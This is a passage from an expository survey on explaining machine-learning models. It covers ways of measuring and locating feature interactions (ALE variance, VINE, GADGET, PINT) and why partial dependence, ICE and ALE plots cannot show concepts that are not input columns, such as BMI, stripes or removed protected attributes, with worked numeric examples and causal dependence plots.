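Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, instead measure a feature's main-effect importance by the variance of its ALE curve over the data, and the strength of a pair's interaction by the variance of the pair's second-order ALE surface. In the X1–X2–X3 process, the main-effect importance of X2 is 0 and the interaction of X2 and X3 has a variance of about 8.3. The interaction variance would not change if X1 had a larger coefficient, because the measure does not divide by the total.

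H and the ALE measure can disagree completely when features are correlated. For the product of two standard normal features, the formulas above give these values:

| Correlation | H | ALE main-effect variance, each feature | ALE interaction variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.563 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.036 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the ALE interaction accounts for only 2% of the variance of the predictions, so an additive function would reproduce the other 98% on data like these. If future cases resemble the data, the interaction probably matters little. If someone might set the two features independently, as an engineer can with design variables, H is the more useful warning, provided the model predicts accurately for combinations absent from its training data.

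Zhu and Apley also propose a check for interactions among three or more features. They add up the mean, all the main effects and all the pair interactions, then calculate the share of the predictions' variance that this sum explains. A share near 1 means that these higher-order interactions are negligible.

For models where the share is lower, they introduce "path ALE", a measure of a feature's total effect. It adds up individual local effects along paths through the data, without averaging them first. This gives a collection of curves, and the measure is the variance across all of them. By design, the total effect is never smaller than the main effect, and the two are equal only if the feature has no interactions. A large gap between them is a sign of strong interactions, but it doesn't show which other features are involved.

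In Zhu and Apley's experiments, the path measure ranked features similarly to Shapley and permutation measures when correlations were mild, and more reliably when correlations were strong. (A permutation measure is the drop in accuracy after shuffling a feature's column.) The method is recent, and these tests were run by Zhu and Apley, who invented it.

### VINE: grouping similar ICE curves

A strength measure gives the size of an interaction but not its form. Regional plots show the form by replacing the single average curve with several, each for a group of rows defined by a short rule. In Britton's example, a bike-rental model predicts higher ridership at higher temperatures overall. A regional explanation could add that this is true at weekends, but that temperature matters less on weekdays.

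To find the groups, Britton's VINE (Visual INteraction Effects) clusters a feature's ICE curves by slope, so that curves that rise and fall in the same places are together. It then fits a small decision tree to find a rule that describes each cluster. In the X1–X2–X3 process, the curves for X2 have slopes of −5 and 5, so they would form two clusters, and the tree would separate them by the sign of X3. An overview screen shows one small chart per feature, positioned by the feature's importance and the strength of its interactions.

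To evaluate VINE, Britton predicted the model's output using only the information in the plots. On several datasets, predictions from VINE's plots were better than those from PD plots. Some improvement was to be expected because VINE's plots contain more curves, and the test does not measure how well people understand the plots.

Herbinger and colleagues argue that this kind of clustering can produce misleading interpretations, as their earlier work on *REPID* showed. One likely reason is that VINE forms the clusters before searching for a rule to describe them. If no simple rule fits a cluster, the rule used to describe it also covers some rows whose curves belong in other clusters.

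### GADGET: splitting the data by a rule

GADGET, the method that Herbinger and colleagues propose, searches for the rules directly. The analyst chooses the features whose curves should become more alike and the features that the rules may use. The algorithm then works like a decision tree:

1. Take every possible split, such as "X3 below 0" and "X3 at or above 0".
2. In each of the two resulting regions, measure how far the individual effects lie from their regional average. Square these distances and add them up.
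3. Keep the split with the smallest total.
4. Repeat inside each region until the improvement becomes too small or a region has too few rows.

For PD, the individual effects are ICE curves, each centred on its own mean. The whole calculation for X2 in the X1–X2–X3 process fits in a small table. It assumes 1,000 rows spread evenly over the feature ranges, a grid of −1, 0 and 1 for X2, and no noise:

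| Split | First region | Second region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 50,000 |
| X1 at 0 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| X3 at 0.5 | 33,333 | 0 | 33,333 |
| X3 at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before any split, the average curve is flat and every ICE curve is 5 away from it at both ends, so the squared distances sum to 2 × 1,000 × 25 = 50,000. Splitting on X1 doesn't help because each half still contains both slopes. Splitting X3 at 0.5 makes only the upper region uniform. Splitting it at 0 makes all the curves in each region coincide, so GADGET chooses this split. The flat PD curve becomes two regional curves, one with slope −5 for negative X3 and one with slope 5 for the rest. The split also shows that X3 is the feature that interacts with the plotted feature.

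Herbinger and colleagues ran GADGET on data from a similar process with slopes of −3 and 3. They trained a neural network on 500 rows, and GADGET split X3 at −0.003. This one split removed about 99% of the differences between individual effects, summed over all three features.

GADGET can also use ALE, in which case it looks for regions where the local effects within each interval vary little. In the X1–X2–X3 process, the ALE curve of X2 is flat, but the slopes in every interval have a standard deviation of 5. The ALE variant *RHALE* displays this standard deviation next to the curve and chooses the width of the intervals automatically. The spread would alert a reader to the interaction that the ALE curve doesn't show, but only a split or a two-feature plot would show that it involves X3.

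The third option is SHAP, a family of fast methods for estimating Shapley values. A SHAP dependence plot shows each row's Shapley value for one feature against that feature's value. Shapley values split an interaction equally among the features involved, so each feature receives half of a two-feature interaction and a third of a three-feature one. Interactions among more features are therefore harder to find with SHAP, unless the analyst recalculates the values inside each new region.

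### How reliable the splits are

In their simulations, Herbinger and colleagues knew the correct split and could count how often GADGET found it. They repeated the process with slopes of −3 and 3 thirty times, with 1,000 rows each time and different correlations between X1 and X3. Up to a correlation of 0.7, the first split was always on X3. At 0.9, the results for neural networks depended on the type of effect:

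| Individual effects | First split on X3 | Range of split points |
|---|---|---|
| ALE | 100% | 0.10 |
| SHAP | 97% | 0.15 |
| PD | 70% | 0.19 |

In the other PD runs, GADGET split on X1, the feature correlated with X3. The networks' accuracy on new data did not reveal the problem, because it was about as good as the noise allowed. When the networks were replaced by an additive model that included the correct interaction term, GADGET with PD split on X3 in 97% of runs even at this correlation, so the main problem was how the networks extrapolated.

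ALE did less well than PD on the number of regions. In a simulation where the correct number was five, GADGET usually produced five with PD. With ALE, the median was seven for an XGBoost model and nine for a random forest. Extra regions do not make the curves wrong, but they give the reader more plots to compare and suggest distinctions that do not exist in the simulated process.

A model can also learn an interaction that does not exist. Herbinger and colleagues tested this with the function x1 + x2 + x3 − 2·x1·x2, where x3 is x2 plus a little noise. Only x1 and x2 interact, but a model can easily use x3 in place of x2. When GADGET could use all the features, it also split on x3, and sometimes on a fourth feature that had no effect.

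Their remedy, a procedure called PINT, decides in advance which features to include. PINT shuffles the target column, retrains the model and measures how much each feature's effect varies from row to row. Any variation that remains after shuffling comes from noise and from the way the model learns. PINT repeats the shuffling and retraining at least 100 times and keeps a feature only if its effect varies more in the original model than in 95% of the shuffled versions. In this simulation, it always excluded x3 and the irrelevant feature, and it nearly always kept x1 and x2. The few misses occurred with ALE.

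In another 1,000 simulations with independent features and a target of pure noise, PINT wrongly selected each feature about 5% of the time, as intended. When two features interacted, it detected them more often as the interaction grew stronger, and false alarms for the other features fell to zero. Herbinger and colleagues do not call PINT a formal statistical test, because shuffling removes every effect, not just the interactions. They also construct a case with strongly dependent features where false alarms can exceed 5%.

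### Bike rentals and recidivism scores

For a random forest that predicts hourly bike rentals, PINT kept only two of ten features, hour and working day. GADGET with ALE then made one split, between working days and other days, which removed 88% of the differences. The regional curve for working days peaks at the rush hours and dips around noon and in the afternoon, while the curve for other days has the opposite pattern.

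Temperature did not pass PINT, but Herbinger and colleagues added it anyway because it plausibly matters to cyclists. GADGET then split the working days by temperature, which removed a further 15% of the differences in the effect of hour but hardly changed the differences in the effect of temperature. Herbinger and colleagues call such interactions asymmetric. Under the definition used here, an interaction always involves both features equally, so the asymmetry is in how much of each feature's variation the split explains.

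Regional plots can also reveal unequal treatment that averages hide. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model on 3,373 defendants to reproduce the high or low risk ratings from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In the ordinary PD plots, the predicted risk was slightly higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, and slightly higher for women than for men. GADGET divided the defendants by age, at about 32, and then by number of prior crimes. The differences by ethnicity and gender were especially large among older defendants with more prior crimes and younger defendants with fewer. These results describe the trained model, and Herbinger and colleagues caution that the results do not show how COMPAS itself works.

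### Interactions that remain hard to find

GADGET works best when an interaction switches at a threshold, as it does at X3 = 0. When an effect changes gradually, no finite number of regions captures it fully. For f = x1·x2 with x2 uniform between −1 and 1, the slope in x1 equals x2, so it varies continuously over that range. One split at x2 = 0 removes 75% of the variance of the slopes, and four equal regions remove about 94%. A two-feature plot would show this interaction more simply.

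The number of combinations is another obstacle. *Spambase*-style data describe each email with 57 features, which form 1,596 pairs and 29,260 groups of three. For a spam filter trained on 4,601 such emails, Herbinger and colleagues first discarded each feature whose ICE curves all had nearly the same shape, which left 30 features. PINT reduced these to 12. GADGET then found five regions that explained 67% of the variation in the remaining features' ICE curves. A different model of the same emails could have produced different regions.

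Interactions among three or more features are even harder to find, although GADGET can find some of them. In the simulation with five correct regions, the slope in x1 depended on four other features. The slope was 1 or 4 when x3 was zero or less, depending on x4, and −1, −3 or −5 otherwise, depending on x5 and x2. All versions of GADGET split on x3 first. For the XGBoost model, the versions with PD, ALE and recalculated SHAP values then split on x4 and x5 in about 90% of runs, compared with only 10% for the version that used SHAP values without recalculating them.

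In this process, splitting on x3 alone separates the positive slopes from the negative ones. No single split does this for the function x1·x2·x3 if x2 and x3 are independent and each equals −1 or 1 with equal probability, and x1 is independent of both with mean zero. Every one-feature and two-feature PD and ALE plot is then flat, and Zhu and Apley's check gives a share of 0. H for each feature against all the others is 1, which shows that each feature interacts, but not with which others. GADGET's search also fails. The slope in x1 is x2·x3, which is −1 in half the rows and 1 in the other half. After a split on x2, each region still contains both slopes in equal numbers. A second split, on x3, would separate them completely, but the stopping rule ends the search because the first split brings no improvement.

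## Why these plots can show only features in the data

The methods in the previous section all search for interactions among columns of the data, but many questions about a model concern something that has no column. For example, a doctor may want to know how obesity changes the predictions of Chen and colleagues' mortality model, although none of its four inputs records obesity. PD, ICE and ALE plots cannot show this directly, no matter how accurate the model is or how many rows the data has.

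### The argument from inputs

The reason is a short argument:

1. PD, ICE and ALE plots all change the entries in one or two chosen columns and run f on the altered rows.
2. The quantity on the axis must therefore be an input of f, and its range of values comes from the data.
3. A concept with no column has no entries to change.

So none of the three methods can plot the effect of such a concept.

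The formulas show why this holds for ALE as well as PD. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz, 2023) gives both, and each treats f as a function of the predictors x1 and x2. PD substitutes a value for x1, and ALE takes the derivative of f with respect to x1. Obesity is not an argument of f, so f has no derivative with respect to it. ALE would also need a column of obesity values to sort the rows into intervals.

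According to the scikit-learn documentation, the library's partial dependence function generates the grid values from the data, and these values form the axis of the plot.

Hansen and Loftus (2023) write in *Model-Agnostic Auditing* that, by definition, methods like PD "will only show relationships with variables that are explicit inputs to an algorithm".

Adding the concept to the table does not help if f was trained without it. Suppose a doctor records whether each patient is obese, and someone then changes that entry from "no" to "yes" in every row. The model does not use the new column, so no prediction changes and the curve is flat. The slides *Model-agnostic explanations and their limitations*, by Loftus, Bynum and colleagues, state that PD and SHAP "always show 0 effect" for an attribute that the model does not take as an input. For SHAP, this is true only of the version that averages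 over the marginal distribution.

The limit also applies to anything that f computes internally. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that model-agnostic methods use only the input data and the final predictions. A neural network trained on the four mortality inputs might compute something close to obesity in an internal layer. PD, ICE and ALE plots would not reveal it, because they don't use the internal layers.

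How much this matters depends on the data. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, call the reliance on raw input features a "fundamental limitation" of most current methods for explaining models of tabular data. They argue that a single concept such as socio-economic status is easier to understand than separate effects of age and zip code. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) similarly notes that people usually think about health records in more abstract terms than a particular lab result. However, *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) points out that the columns of a table, unlike pixels, are often understandable as they are.

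### Where a concept can be

There are four cases, and a different obstacle arises in each:

| Where the concept is | Example | Obstacle to plotting it |
|---|---|---|
| in a column | age | none |
| in a known formula of columns | body mass index | one value of the concept fits many combinations of inputs |
| in a joint pattern of inputs | "striped" | no single input carries the concept |
| nowhere in the data | diet, if no column reflects it | there is nothing to change |

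If the concept is a column that f uses, the plots work as the earlier sections describe. A word for a range of values can still be vague, though. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* contrasts "high sugar content" with 70 g of sugar per 100 g of a product. A PD curve for sugar shows the average prediction at every level, and the reader can decide where "high" begins. But "the effect of high sugar" is still not one number. If "high" means 20 g or more, a product can become high in sugar by going from 19 g to 21 g or from 5 g to 70 g. If the PD curve is a straight line with a slope of 0.01 per gram, the first change raises the average prediction by 0.02 and the second by 0.65.

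### A known formula: body mass index

Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. If a table has columns for weight and height, we can calculate BMI for every row and get a range of values for the axis. But BMI is not an input of f. To plot a prediction at a BMI of 25, we would have to enter a weight and a height, and infinitely many pairs give 25.

Take a person who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall, with a BMI of 22.9, and suppose that

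f = weight − 0.5 · height in cm.

The person can reach a BMI of 25 in many ways:

| Route to a BMI of 25 | Weight (kg) | Height (m) | f | Change in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting point (BMI 22.9) | 70 | 1.75 | −17.5 | – |
| only weight changes | 76.6 | 1.75 | −10.9 | +6.6 |
| only height changes | 70 | 1.673 | −13.7 | +3.8 |
| both rise | 100 | 2.00 | 0 | +17.5 |
| both fall | 56.25 | 1.50 | −18.75 | −1.25 |

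BMI rises by the same amount each time, but the prediction can rise a lot, rise a little or fall. The effect of BMI on this prediction is therefore undefined until someone chooses a route.

Even a reader who knows everything about f cannot state the effect of BMI, and averaging and interactions are not the cause. The function is additive, so every ICE curve for weight has a slope of 1, and the PD and ALE curves show the effects of weight and height exactly.

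The question often suggests which features to change. A doctor who asks how a higher BMI would affect an adult patient's risk probably means a higher weight at the same height, which the patient's ICE curve for weight shows. For a growing child, weight and height would both change. Choosing which features to change takes knowledge about people that neither f nor the table contains.

The exception is a function that depends on BMI alone. If f equals BMI, any change in weight and height that takes BMI from 22.9 to 25 raises the prediction by 2.1, so the effect is well defined. Even then, the feature axes of PD, ICE and ALE plots can show only weight and height.

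Adding BMI to the inputs gives the concept a column, but it creates another problem if weight and height are still inputs. A PD plot for BMI then uses impossible combinations of values, such as a person who weighs 70 kg, is 1.75 m tall and has a BMI of 30. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) points out that holding the other features fixed may have no meaning if the features are "mutually constitutive", as population, GDP and GDP per capita are.

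The software will still draw a curve, because f accepts any three numbers. The curve depends on which columns the model uses. A model that returns the BMI column and a model that computes weight/height² give the same prediction for every possible person, but the PD curve for BMI has a slope of 1 for the first model and is flat for the second. ALE uses smaller steps but gives the same two results, because changing BMI by even 0.1 at a fixed weight and height means it no longer equals weight/height².

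### A joint pattern: stripes

An image classifier's inputs are the colour values of pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values, and no single value shows whether the image contains something striped. That information is only in how the pixels relate to each other. Mumuni and Mumuni write that pixels in isolation give no relevant clues to the model's decision.

Each pixel value is an input with a range, so a PD plot for one pixel is easy to compute, but few people would want to know how the average prediction changes with that pixel's value.

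A small example shows what such a plot misses. Suppose that an image is a row of four pixels, each black (0) or white (1), and that all 16 possible images are equally common. A model returns 1 for the two striped images, 0101 and 1010, and 0 for the others.

Setting the first pixel to black makes 2 of the 16 images striped, and so does setting it to white. The PD curve is therefore flat at 1/8, even though the model only detects stripes. The ALE curve is flat too, because the pixels are independent here. Of the 16 ICE curves for the first pixel, two rise, two fall and 12 stay at zero. The crossing curves show that the pixel interacts with others, but not that the pattern is a stripe.

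A plot of two pixels shows a little more. The average prediction is 1/4 when the first pixel is black and the second white, or the reverse, and 0 when the two have the same colour. The plot shows that the first two pixels must differ for the model to return 1. But a model that returns 1 for the mirror-image patterns 0110 and 1001 has the same plot for these two pixels.

With four pixels, the six possible pairs are enough to tell these two models apart, but the full-sized image has about 11.3 billion pairs. Plotting more pixels at once doesn't solve this problem because, according to scikit-learn's documentation, the limits of human perception usually restrict a plot to one or two features.

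### Nothing in the data

The inputs to a model may contain no information about some concepts. Mumuni and Mumuni mention diet, stress and genetics as factors that can affect how a patient responds to a new treatment. Suppose a model predicts the response from age and dose, and diet is independent of both. Two patients of the same age on the same dose then get the same prediction, whatever they eat.

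Here diet has no effect on the prediction, so the plots leave out nothing about f. Diet may still have a large effect on the patient, in which case the model's errors will be larger.

By contrast, a classifier that detects stripes does respond to them, but its plots don't show this. A reader with only the plots cannot distinguish a concept that f uses through a joint pattern from one that f cannot use at all. Many concepts are between these extremes because the features partly reflect them. Diet, for example, affects weight and blood pressure, so a model with those columns can respond to diet indirectly.

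### Concepts that look like interactions

When f uses a concept made of several columns, the plots usually show it as an interaction among those columns. If f equals BMI, an extra kilogram adds 0.33 to the prediction for a person 1.75 m tall and 0.39 for a person 1.60 m tall. The ICE curves for weight therefore have different slopes, and a second-order ALE plot of weight and height shows a nonzero interaction.

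Karolczak and Stefanowski build this into their definition of a concept in tabular data as a coherent interaction of specific feature values that the model uses as a unit. One of their examples is "luxury property", a home of at least 250 m² that is no more than 2 km from the centre and was built in 2020 or later.

Suppose a model adds 100,000 to the price of every luxury property, and 20% of homes are central enough to qualify and 10% are new enough. If location and year are independent, 2% of homes meet both conditions. The PD curve for area then has a step of 2,000 at 250 m². A two-feature PD plot of area and distance has a step of 10,000 for large central homes. The full 100,000 appears only on the ICE curves of the 2% of homes that meet the other two conditions, where it looks like an effect of area.

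Some concepts that combine several columns don't show up as interactions. If a table lists mortgage and card debt separately, a model that returns total debt is additive, and the plots show two straight lines with the same slope. BMI also has no interaction on a log scale, because log(BMI) = log(weight) − 2·log(height).

Finding an interaction also does not identify the concept behind it. Consider one model that flags everyone with a BMI over 25, and another that flags everyone whose weight in kilograms exceeds 0.85 times their height in centimetres minus 72. The thresholds compare as follows:

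| Height | Weight at a BMI of 25 | Weight under the linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.60 m | 64.0 kg | 64.0 kg |
| 1.70 m | 72.25 kg | 72.5 kg |
| 1.80 m | 81.0 kg | 81.0 kg |

Between these heights, the two rules differ by at most 0.25 kg. Their two-feature plots would look the same, so a reader could not tell from them whether the model uses BMI or a simpler rule of thumb.

Even a plot that shows the exact region cannot show which concept it represents. Karolczak and Stefanowski describe "financial instability" as an income between $15,000 and $25,000 combined with debt above $5,000. Someone who saw high predicted risk in this region might instead call it "recent graduates with student loans". To choose between these descriptions, an analyst would need to know which people in the region are graduates, and the income and debt columns do not record that.

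An interaction may also correspond to no human concept. Karolczak and Stefanowski imagine a model that predicts financial risk from applicant numbers between 1,000 and 5,000 combined with times after noon. This combination would probably be an accident of the training data, and finding it would be a good reason to distrust the model. But the plot would look much like one for financial instability, and the reader could notice the problem only from the column names.

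### Auditing for an attribute that is not an input

The hardest case in practice is a protected attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, that a company has removed from a model's inputs. The model can still treat groups differently because other features are correlated with the attribute.

Hashemi and colleagues list controlling bias as one use of PD plots. This works for gender only if gender is an input. Hansen and Loftus consider an outside auditor who can only enter data and record predictions. They warn that a model without an attribute such as gender can still discriminate through proxies, features that stand in for the missing attribute, and that a PD plot may not reveal this. PD plots can also hide discrimination through mediators, features that the attribute influences and that influence the prediction.

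As an example, Hansen and Loftus simulated 2,000 job seekers. Experience rises with age, but at different rates for the two genders. The chance of an interview rises with experience, and it also rises with age for one gender but falls with age for the other. They trained one model on experience alone and another on experience, age and gender, with the correct interactions.

The PD plot of the experience-only model is one curve of the predicted chance of an interview against experience. The model gives the same prediction to a man and a woman with equal experience, so there is no gender effect to plot. But if one gender has had fewer opportunities to gain experience, its members get lower predictions on average. For the model that includes age and gender, Hansen and Loftus could draw separate curves for different groups because both are inputs, and they did so.

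Another concept missing from the training data is whether a job seeker applied. In the simulation, only 42% of job seekers apply (23% of one gender and 63% of the other), and the training data contain only applicants. A column for applying would have the same value in every row, so a grid taken from the data would contain one value and the plot would be a single point.

A simpler example with exact numbers shows where the effect of a removed attribute goes. Suppose that past interview scores equal experience + 2·G, where G is 1 for men and −1 for women, in equal numbers. Experience averages 1 for men and −1 for women on some scale, with a variance of 1 within each group. Linear regression on a large sample gives these results:

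| | Gender is an input | Gender is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction function | experience + 2·G | 2 · experience |
| PD slope for experience | 1 | 2 |
| Gap between men and women in the PD plot for gender | 4 | none, or no plot |
| Gap between men's and women's average predictions | 6 | 4 |

Removing gender reduces the gap in average predictions only from 6 to 4, while the gap in the PD plot disappears. The effect has moved to experience, whose slope doubles because experience now also serves as a proxy for gender. The PD curve for experience correctly describes f, but an auditor who looks at it would conclude only that predictions rise steeply with experience.

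Even when gender is an input, the PD plot shows only 4 of the total gap of 6, because it holds experience fixed while changing gender. The other 2 come from men's greater experience. Loftus and colleagues say in their slides that PD and SHAP usually show only direct effects and so detect only direct discrimination. A flat curve for ethnicity cannot rule out indirect discrimination, which, under the European Union definition they quote, covers rules that put people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage without an objective justification.

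Interactions can hide a proxy completely. Suppose an application form has two yes-or-no questions, coded 1 and −1. Every man answers yes to both or no to both, every woman answers yes to one and no to the other, and each answer is equally common among men and women. A model that multiplies the two answers returns 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. With equal numbers of men and women, the two answers are independent, so the PD and ALE curves for both questions are flat, as they were for x1·x2 with independent features. The ICE curves cross, and a two-feature plot shows high predictions when the answers agree, but the plots don't show that the applicants whose answers agree are men. Real proxies are rarely this perfect, and more often each feature is correlated with the attribute by itself, so its own curve may give a well-informed auditor a clue.

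Hansen and Loftus conclude that their examples cast doubt on using any model-agnostic explanation in audits of this kind. They also warn that plots can be especially deceptive because people tend to believe what they see. Their simulation shows that PD plots can miss unfairness, but not how often. They leave other methods, such as SHAP, to future work.

The word "any" is too strong if it includes simple comparisons of predictions. An auditor who knows each applicant's gender can compare the average predictions for men and women. This would reveal the gap of 4 in the table without access to the model's internals, but it would not show whether the gap is justified or which features cause it. If the company never recorded gender, the auditor would first have to get that information from another source.

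## Ways to plot a concept that is not a feature

Several methods produce plots or scores for a concept that has no column by adding something from outside the table, such as labels for the rows, a causal model or a set of example images. However, the results may not show how changing the concept would change the predictions of the original f.

### Labelling the rows

If someone can label the rows that have the concept, an analyst can colour the ICE curves by that label or average the predictions within each group, without changing the model. For example, a doctor might mark each patient as obese or not and find an average predicted risk of 0.60 for the obese patients and 0.50 for the others.

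Something other than obesity may cause this gap. Suppose the model predicts a risk of age/100, and the obese patients are 60 on average and the others 50. Age then explains the whole gap, and a patient who lost 30 kg would get the same prediction. Like a marginal plot, a comparison by label shows an association and can attribute the effect of one property to another.

Coloured ICE curves can miss a difference that group averages show. In the previous section's application form example, the model multiplies two answers that agree for men and differ for women. The group averages separate men from women completely, but the ICE curves for the first answer form two crossing lines, with half of each group on each line, so colouring by gender separates nothing. Only the dots at the observed answers differ, with men's at a height of 1 and women's at −1. At the other end of each line, the first answer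 has changed, which gives men the women's pattern of answers and women the men's.

### Retraining with a concept column

An analyst who has a label for the concept on every row can add the labels as a column and retrain the model. All three plots then work for the concept as they do for any other feature, but they describe a new model. In the previous section's interview example, including gender halved the slope for experience, so a plot of the retrained model would be wrong about the model the company uses.

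Retraining is also not normally an option for someone analysing a finished model, as Brenning (2021) points out in *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models*. It can lower accuracy too, which fell from 80.1% to 79.1% when Brenning replaced the original features of a satellite image classifier with combinations of them. The loss is small, but two models with similar accuracy may still respond differently to their inputs.

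Another option is to keep f and train a simple second model, called a surrogate, to reproduce its predictions. Seedorff and Brown (2021), in *totalvis*, note that a surrogate supports conclusions about the model, not the data. A surrogate can take the concept label as an input even though f does not. For the model that predicts age/100, a surrogate with only the obesity label would give an effect of 0.10, which is the association again. If age is also an input, the surrogate can match f exactly, and the effect of obesity falls to zero. The estimated effect depends on which other columns the analyst includes.

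### Moving several features together

Many concepts involve several columns, so changing those columns together is a natural alternative. Seedorff and Brown's software, totalvis, does this with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the features with new variables called principal components. Each component is a weighted sum of the features. The first has the largest possible variance, and each later one has the largest variance possible without being correlated with the earlier ones. The software draws a PD plot for a component:

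1. Calculate the components of every row.
2. Set the chosen component to a grid value in every row, and leave the other components alone.
3. Convert the components back into the original features, run f on them and average the predictions.
4. Repeat for the other grid values.

For the rows (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the first principal component is (x1 + x2)/√2 and the second is always zero. Setting the first component to w makes both features equal to w/√2, so the product x1·x2 gives the curve w²/2. The function x1² gives the same curve, although the two functions have different PD and ALE curves for x1. Along this component, x1 and x2 stay equal, as they are in the data, so the curve avoids extrapolation but cannot show how f depends on either feature alone.

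Brenning proposes the same approach for both PD and ALE plots and notes that principal components are uncorrelated, which reduces extrapolation. However, the components are not always independent. In the rows (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the features have zero correlation, but x2 always equals x1². PCA on the unscaled columns leaves them unchanged, so the PD plot still uses combinations that never occur, such as (0, 1).

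Seedorff and Brown tried their method on a random forest that predicts murder rates in US communities from 101 features. The features with the most weight in the first component include median family income, the poverty rate and the share of children who live with two parents. They interpret this component as a neighbourhood's financial status, which has no column in the data. From the richest communities to the poorest, the predicted murder rate first falls and then rises steeply.

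However, the reader chooses the component's name. Living with two parents is not a financial measure, and someone else might call the same component "family stability" without changing the curve.

Effects can also cancel within a component. In one of Seedorff and Brown's simulations, features x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, and the target is x1 − x2 plus a little noise. Increasing the component raises both features, so their difference hardly changes and the curve stays near zero. The software therefore includes a second plot that shifts one feature at a time, which reveals their opposite effects.

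PCA does not use the target, so it can choose a direction that has little to do with the predictions. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 50 features, where the target depended on a weighted sum of five of them. In almost half of the datasets, the totalvis curve trended down instead of up. This comparison may be slightly unfair, because reversing the sign of every weight gives an equally valid component. But even the average trend was not clearly positive.

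### Combined features effect plots

Au and colleagues propose a different plot, which draws one dot for each row:

1. Copy the row's values for a chosen group of features into every row of the table, and leave the other features alone.
2. Run f on the table. The average prediction is the height of the dot.
3. Calculate a weighted sum of the row's values for the group. This is the dot's horizontal position.

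In their illustration with six rows, the predictions for one dot are 0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, so its height is the mean, 0.5. They choose the weights with a version of PCA that favours combinations of a few features related to the target.

The result is a cloud rather than a curve, because rows with the same weighted sum can have different feature values and different average predictions. The horizontal axis can also use other formulas, such as BMI. With the previous section's function of weight and height, two people who both have a BMI of 25 can have dots at −10.9 and 0. The plot shows this ambiguity but does not resolve it. It shows how predictions vary among people with different BMIs, not how changing one person's BMI would affect the prediction.

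A well-chosen sum can even capture the four-pixel stripes. The sum p1 − p2 + p3 − p4, where p1 to p4 are the pixel values, is 2 for the image 1010, −2 for 0101 and in between for the other 14. A plot against this sum is 1 at both ends and 0 elsewhere. But the analyst has to know the pattern beforehand, because PCA does not rank this sum above others when the pixels are independent. In a photograph, stripes can have any position, width and angle, so no single weighted sum of pixels detects them all.

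Choosing the weights by their relation to the target does not guarantee that the direction matches a human concept either. Au and colleagues applied their plot to a model that predicts the personality trait conscientiousness from 1,821 measures of smartphone use. In the group of app features, the main combination involved weather apps, and people who used them more had higher predicted conscientiousness. Au and colleagues plausibly suggest that conscientious people like to be prepared for bad weather, but the axis measures app use, not preparedness.

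### When a direction does match a concept

Brenning's satellite example comes closest to a plot with "striped" on its axis. The model predicts whether each of 1,000 places in the Andes of central Chile has a rock glacier, a mass of creeping, ice-rich ground with a furrowed and ridged surface. Of the model's 46 features, 40 come from filters that respond to stripes of various widths in satellite images. These 40 features are so strongly correlated that an ALE plot for each would be hard to summarize.

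The first principal component of the 40 features is roughly their average, and Brenning interprets it as the overall presence of striped patterns. An ALE plot along this component shows that the model predicts a higher probability of a rock glacier where the stripes are stronger. No column records overall stripedness, so the plot shows the effect of a concept that is not a feature. This works because the filters had already converted pixels into measurements of stripes, so PCA only had to combine them.

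Brenning also lets analysts choose a path through the features, such as a straight line between the centres of two clusters of rows. If patients are labelled as obese or non-obese, the path could run from the average non-obese patient to the average obese patient. This defines a specific path, which BMI alone does not, and the curve correctly describes f along it. But if the obese patients are ten years older on average, moving along the path also increases age by ten years.

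### Causal dependence plots

Principal components show which features vary together in the data. A causal model states which features would change if someone changed one of them. Loftus and colleagues use such a model to decide how to move the other features. Their total dependence plot works as follows:

1. Write down a causal model in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise term.
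2. For each row, find the noise terms that reproduce its observed values.
3. Set the plotted variable to a grid value and recalculate everything that it affects, with the noise terms unchanged.
4. Run f on the new feature values. Draw a curve for each row and the average of the curves.

In Loftus and colleagues' main example, parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S:

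F = 2P³ + noise, S = F − P² + noise.

Suppose that a model has learned the salary formula exactly, so that f = F − P². Raising P from 0.5 to 1 gives these changes:

| Plot | Change in F | Change in −P² | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Total dependence | +1.75 | −0.75 | +1.00 |

For the same f, the PD curve falls because it holds school funding fixed, while the total dependence curve rises because it includes the increase in funding that higher parental income causes. PD plots are the special case of causal dependence plots in which every other feature keeps its observed value.

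The causal model can include variables that f does not use. For example, a model that predicts salary from school funding F alone (f = F) has no PD plot for parental income P. The total dependence plot for P can still be drawn, and it rises by 1.75 between P = 0.5 and P = 1. This is an exception to the limit, because the plot shows how changing something that is not a feature would change the predictions of the original f.

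The same approach works for the protected attribute in the interview example, where f = 2 · experience. If being a man adds 2 to experience in the causal model, the plot for gender shows an effect of 4, which equals the gap between the average predictions for men and women. But if men have more experience only because of how the company selected its sample, the correct total dependence is zero, while the gap in averages is still 4. The data and f are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on the causal assumption.

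Loftus and colleagues deal with uncertainty by plotting the results of several causal models together. In the salary example, they consider a second model in which parental income has no effect on funding. Under that model, raising P from 0.5 to 1 lowers the prediction by 0.75, so an analyst who cannot choose between the models does not know whether the prediction would rise or fall.

The same problem occurs with real data. Loftus and colleagues used an algorithm to infer a causal model from measurements of breast tumours, but it could not determine whether cell size affects cell shape or the reverse. The total dependence of the predictions on cell shape changed with the direction they assumed.

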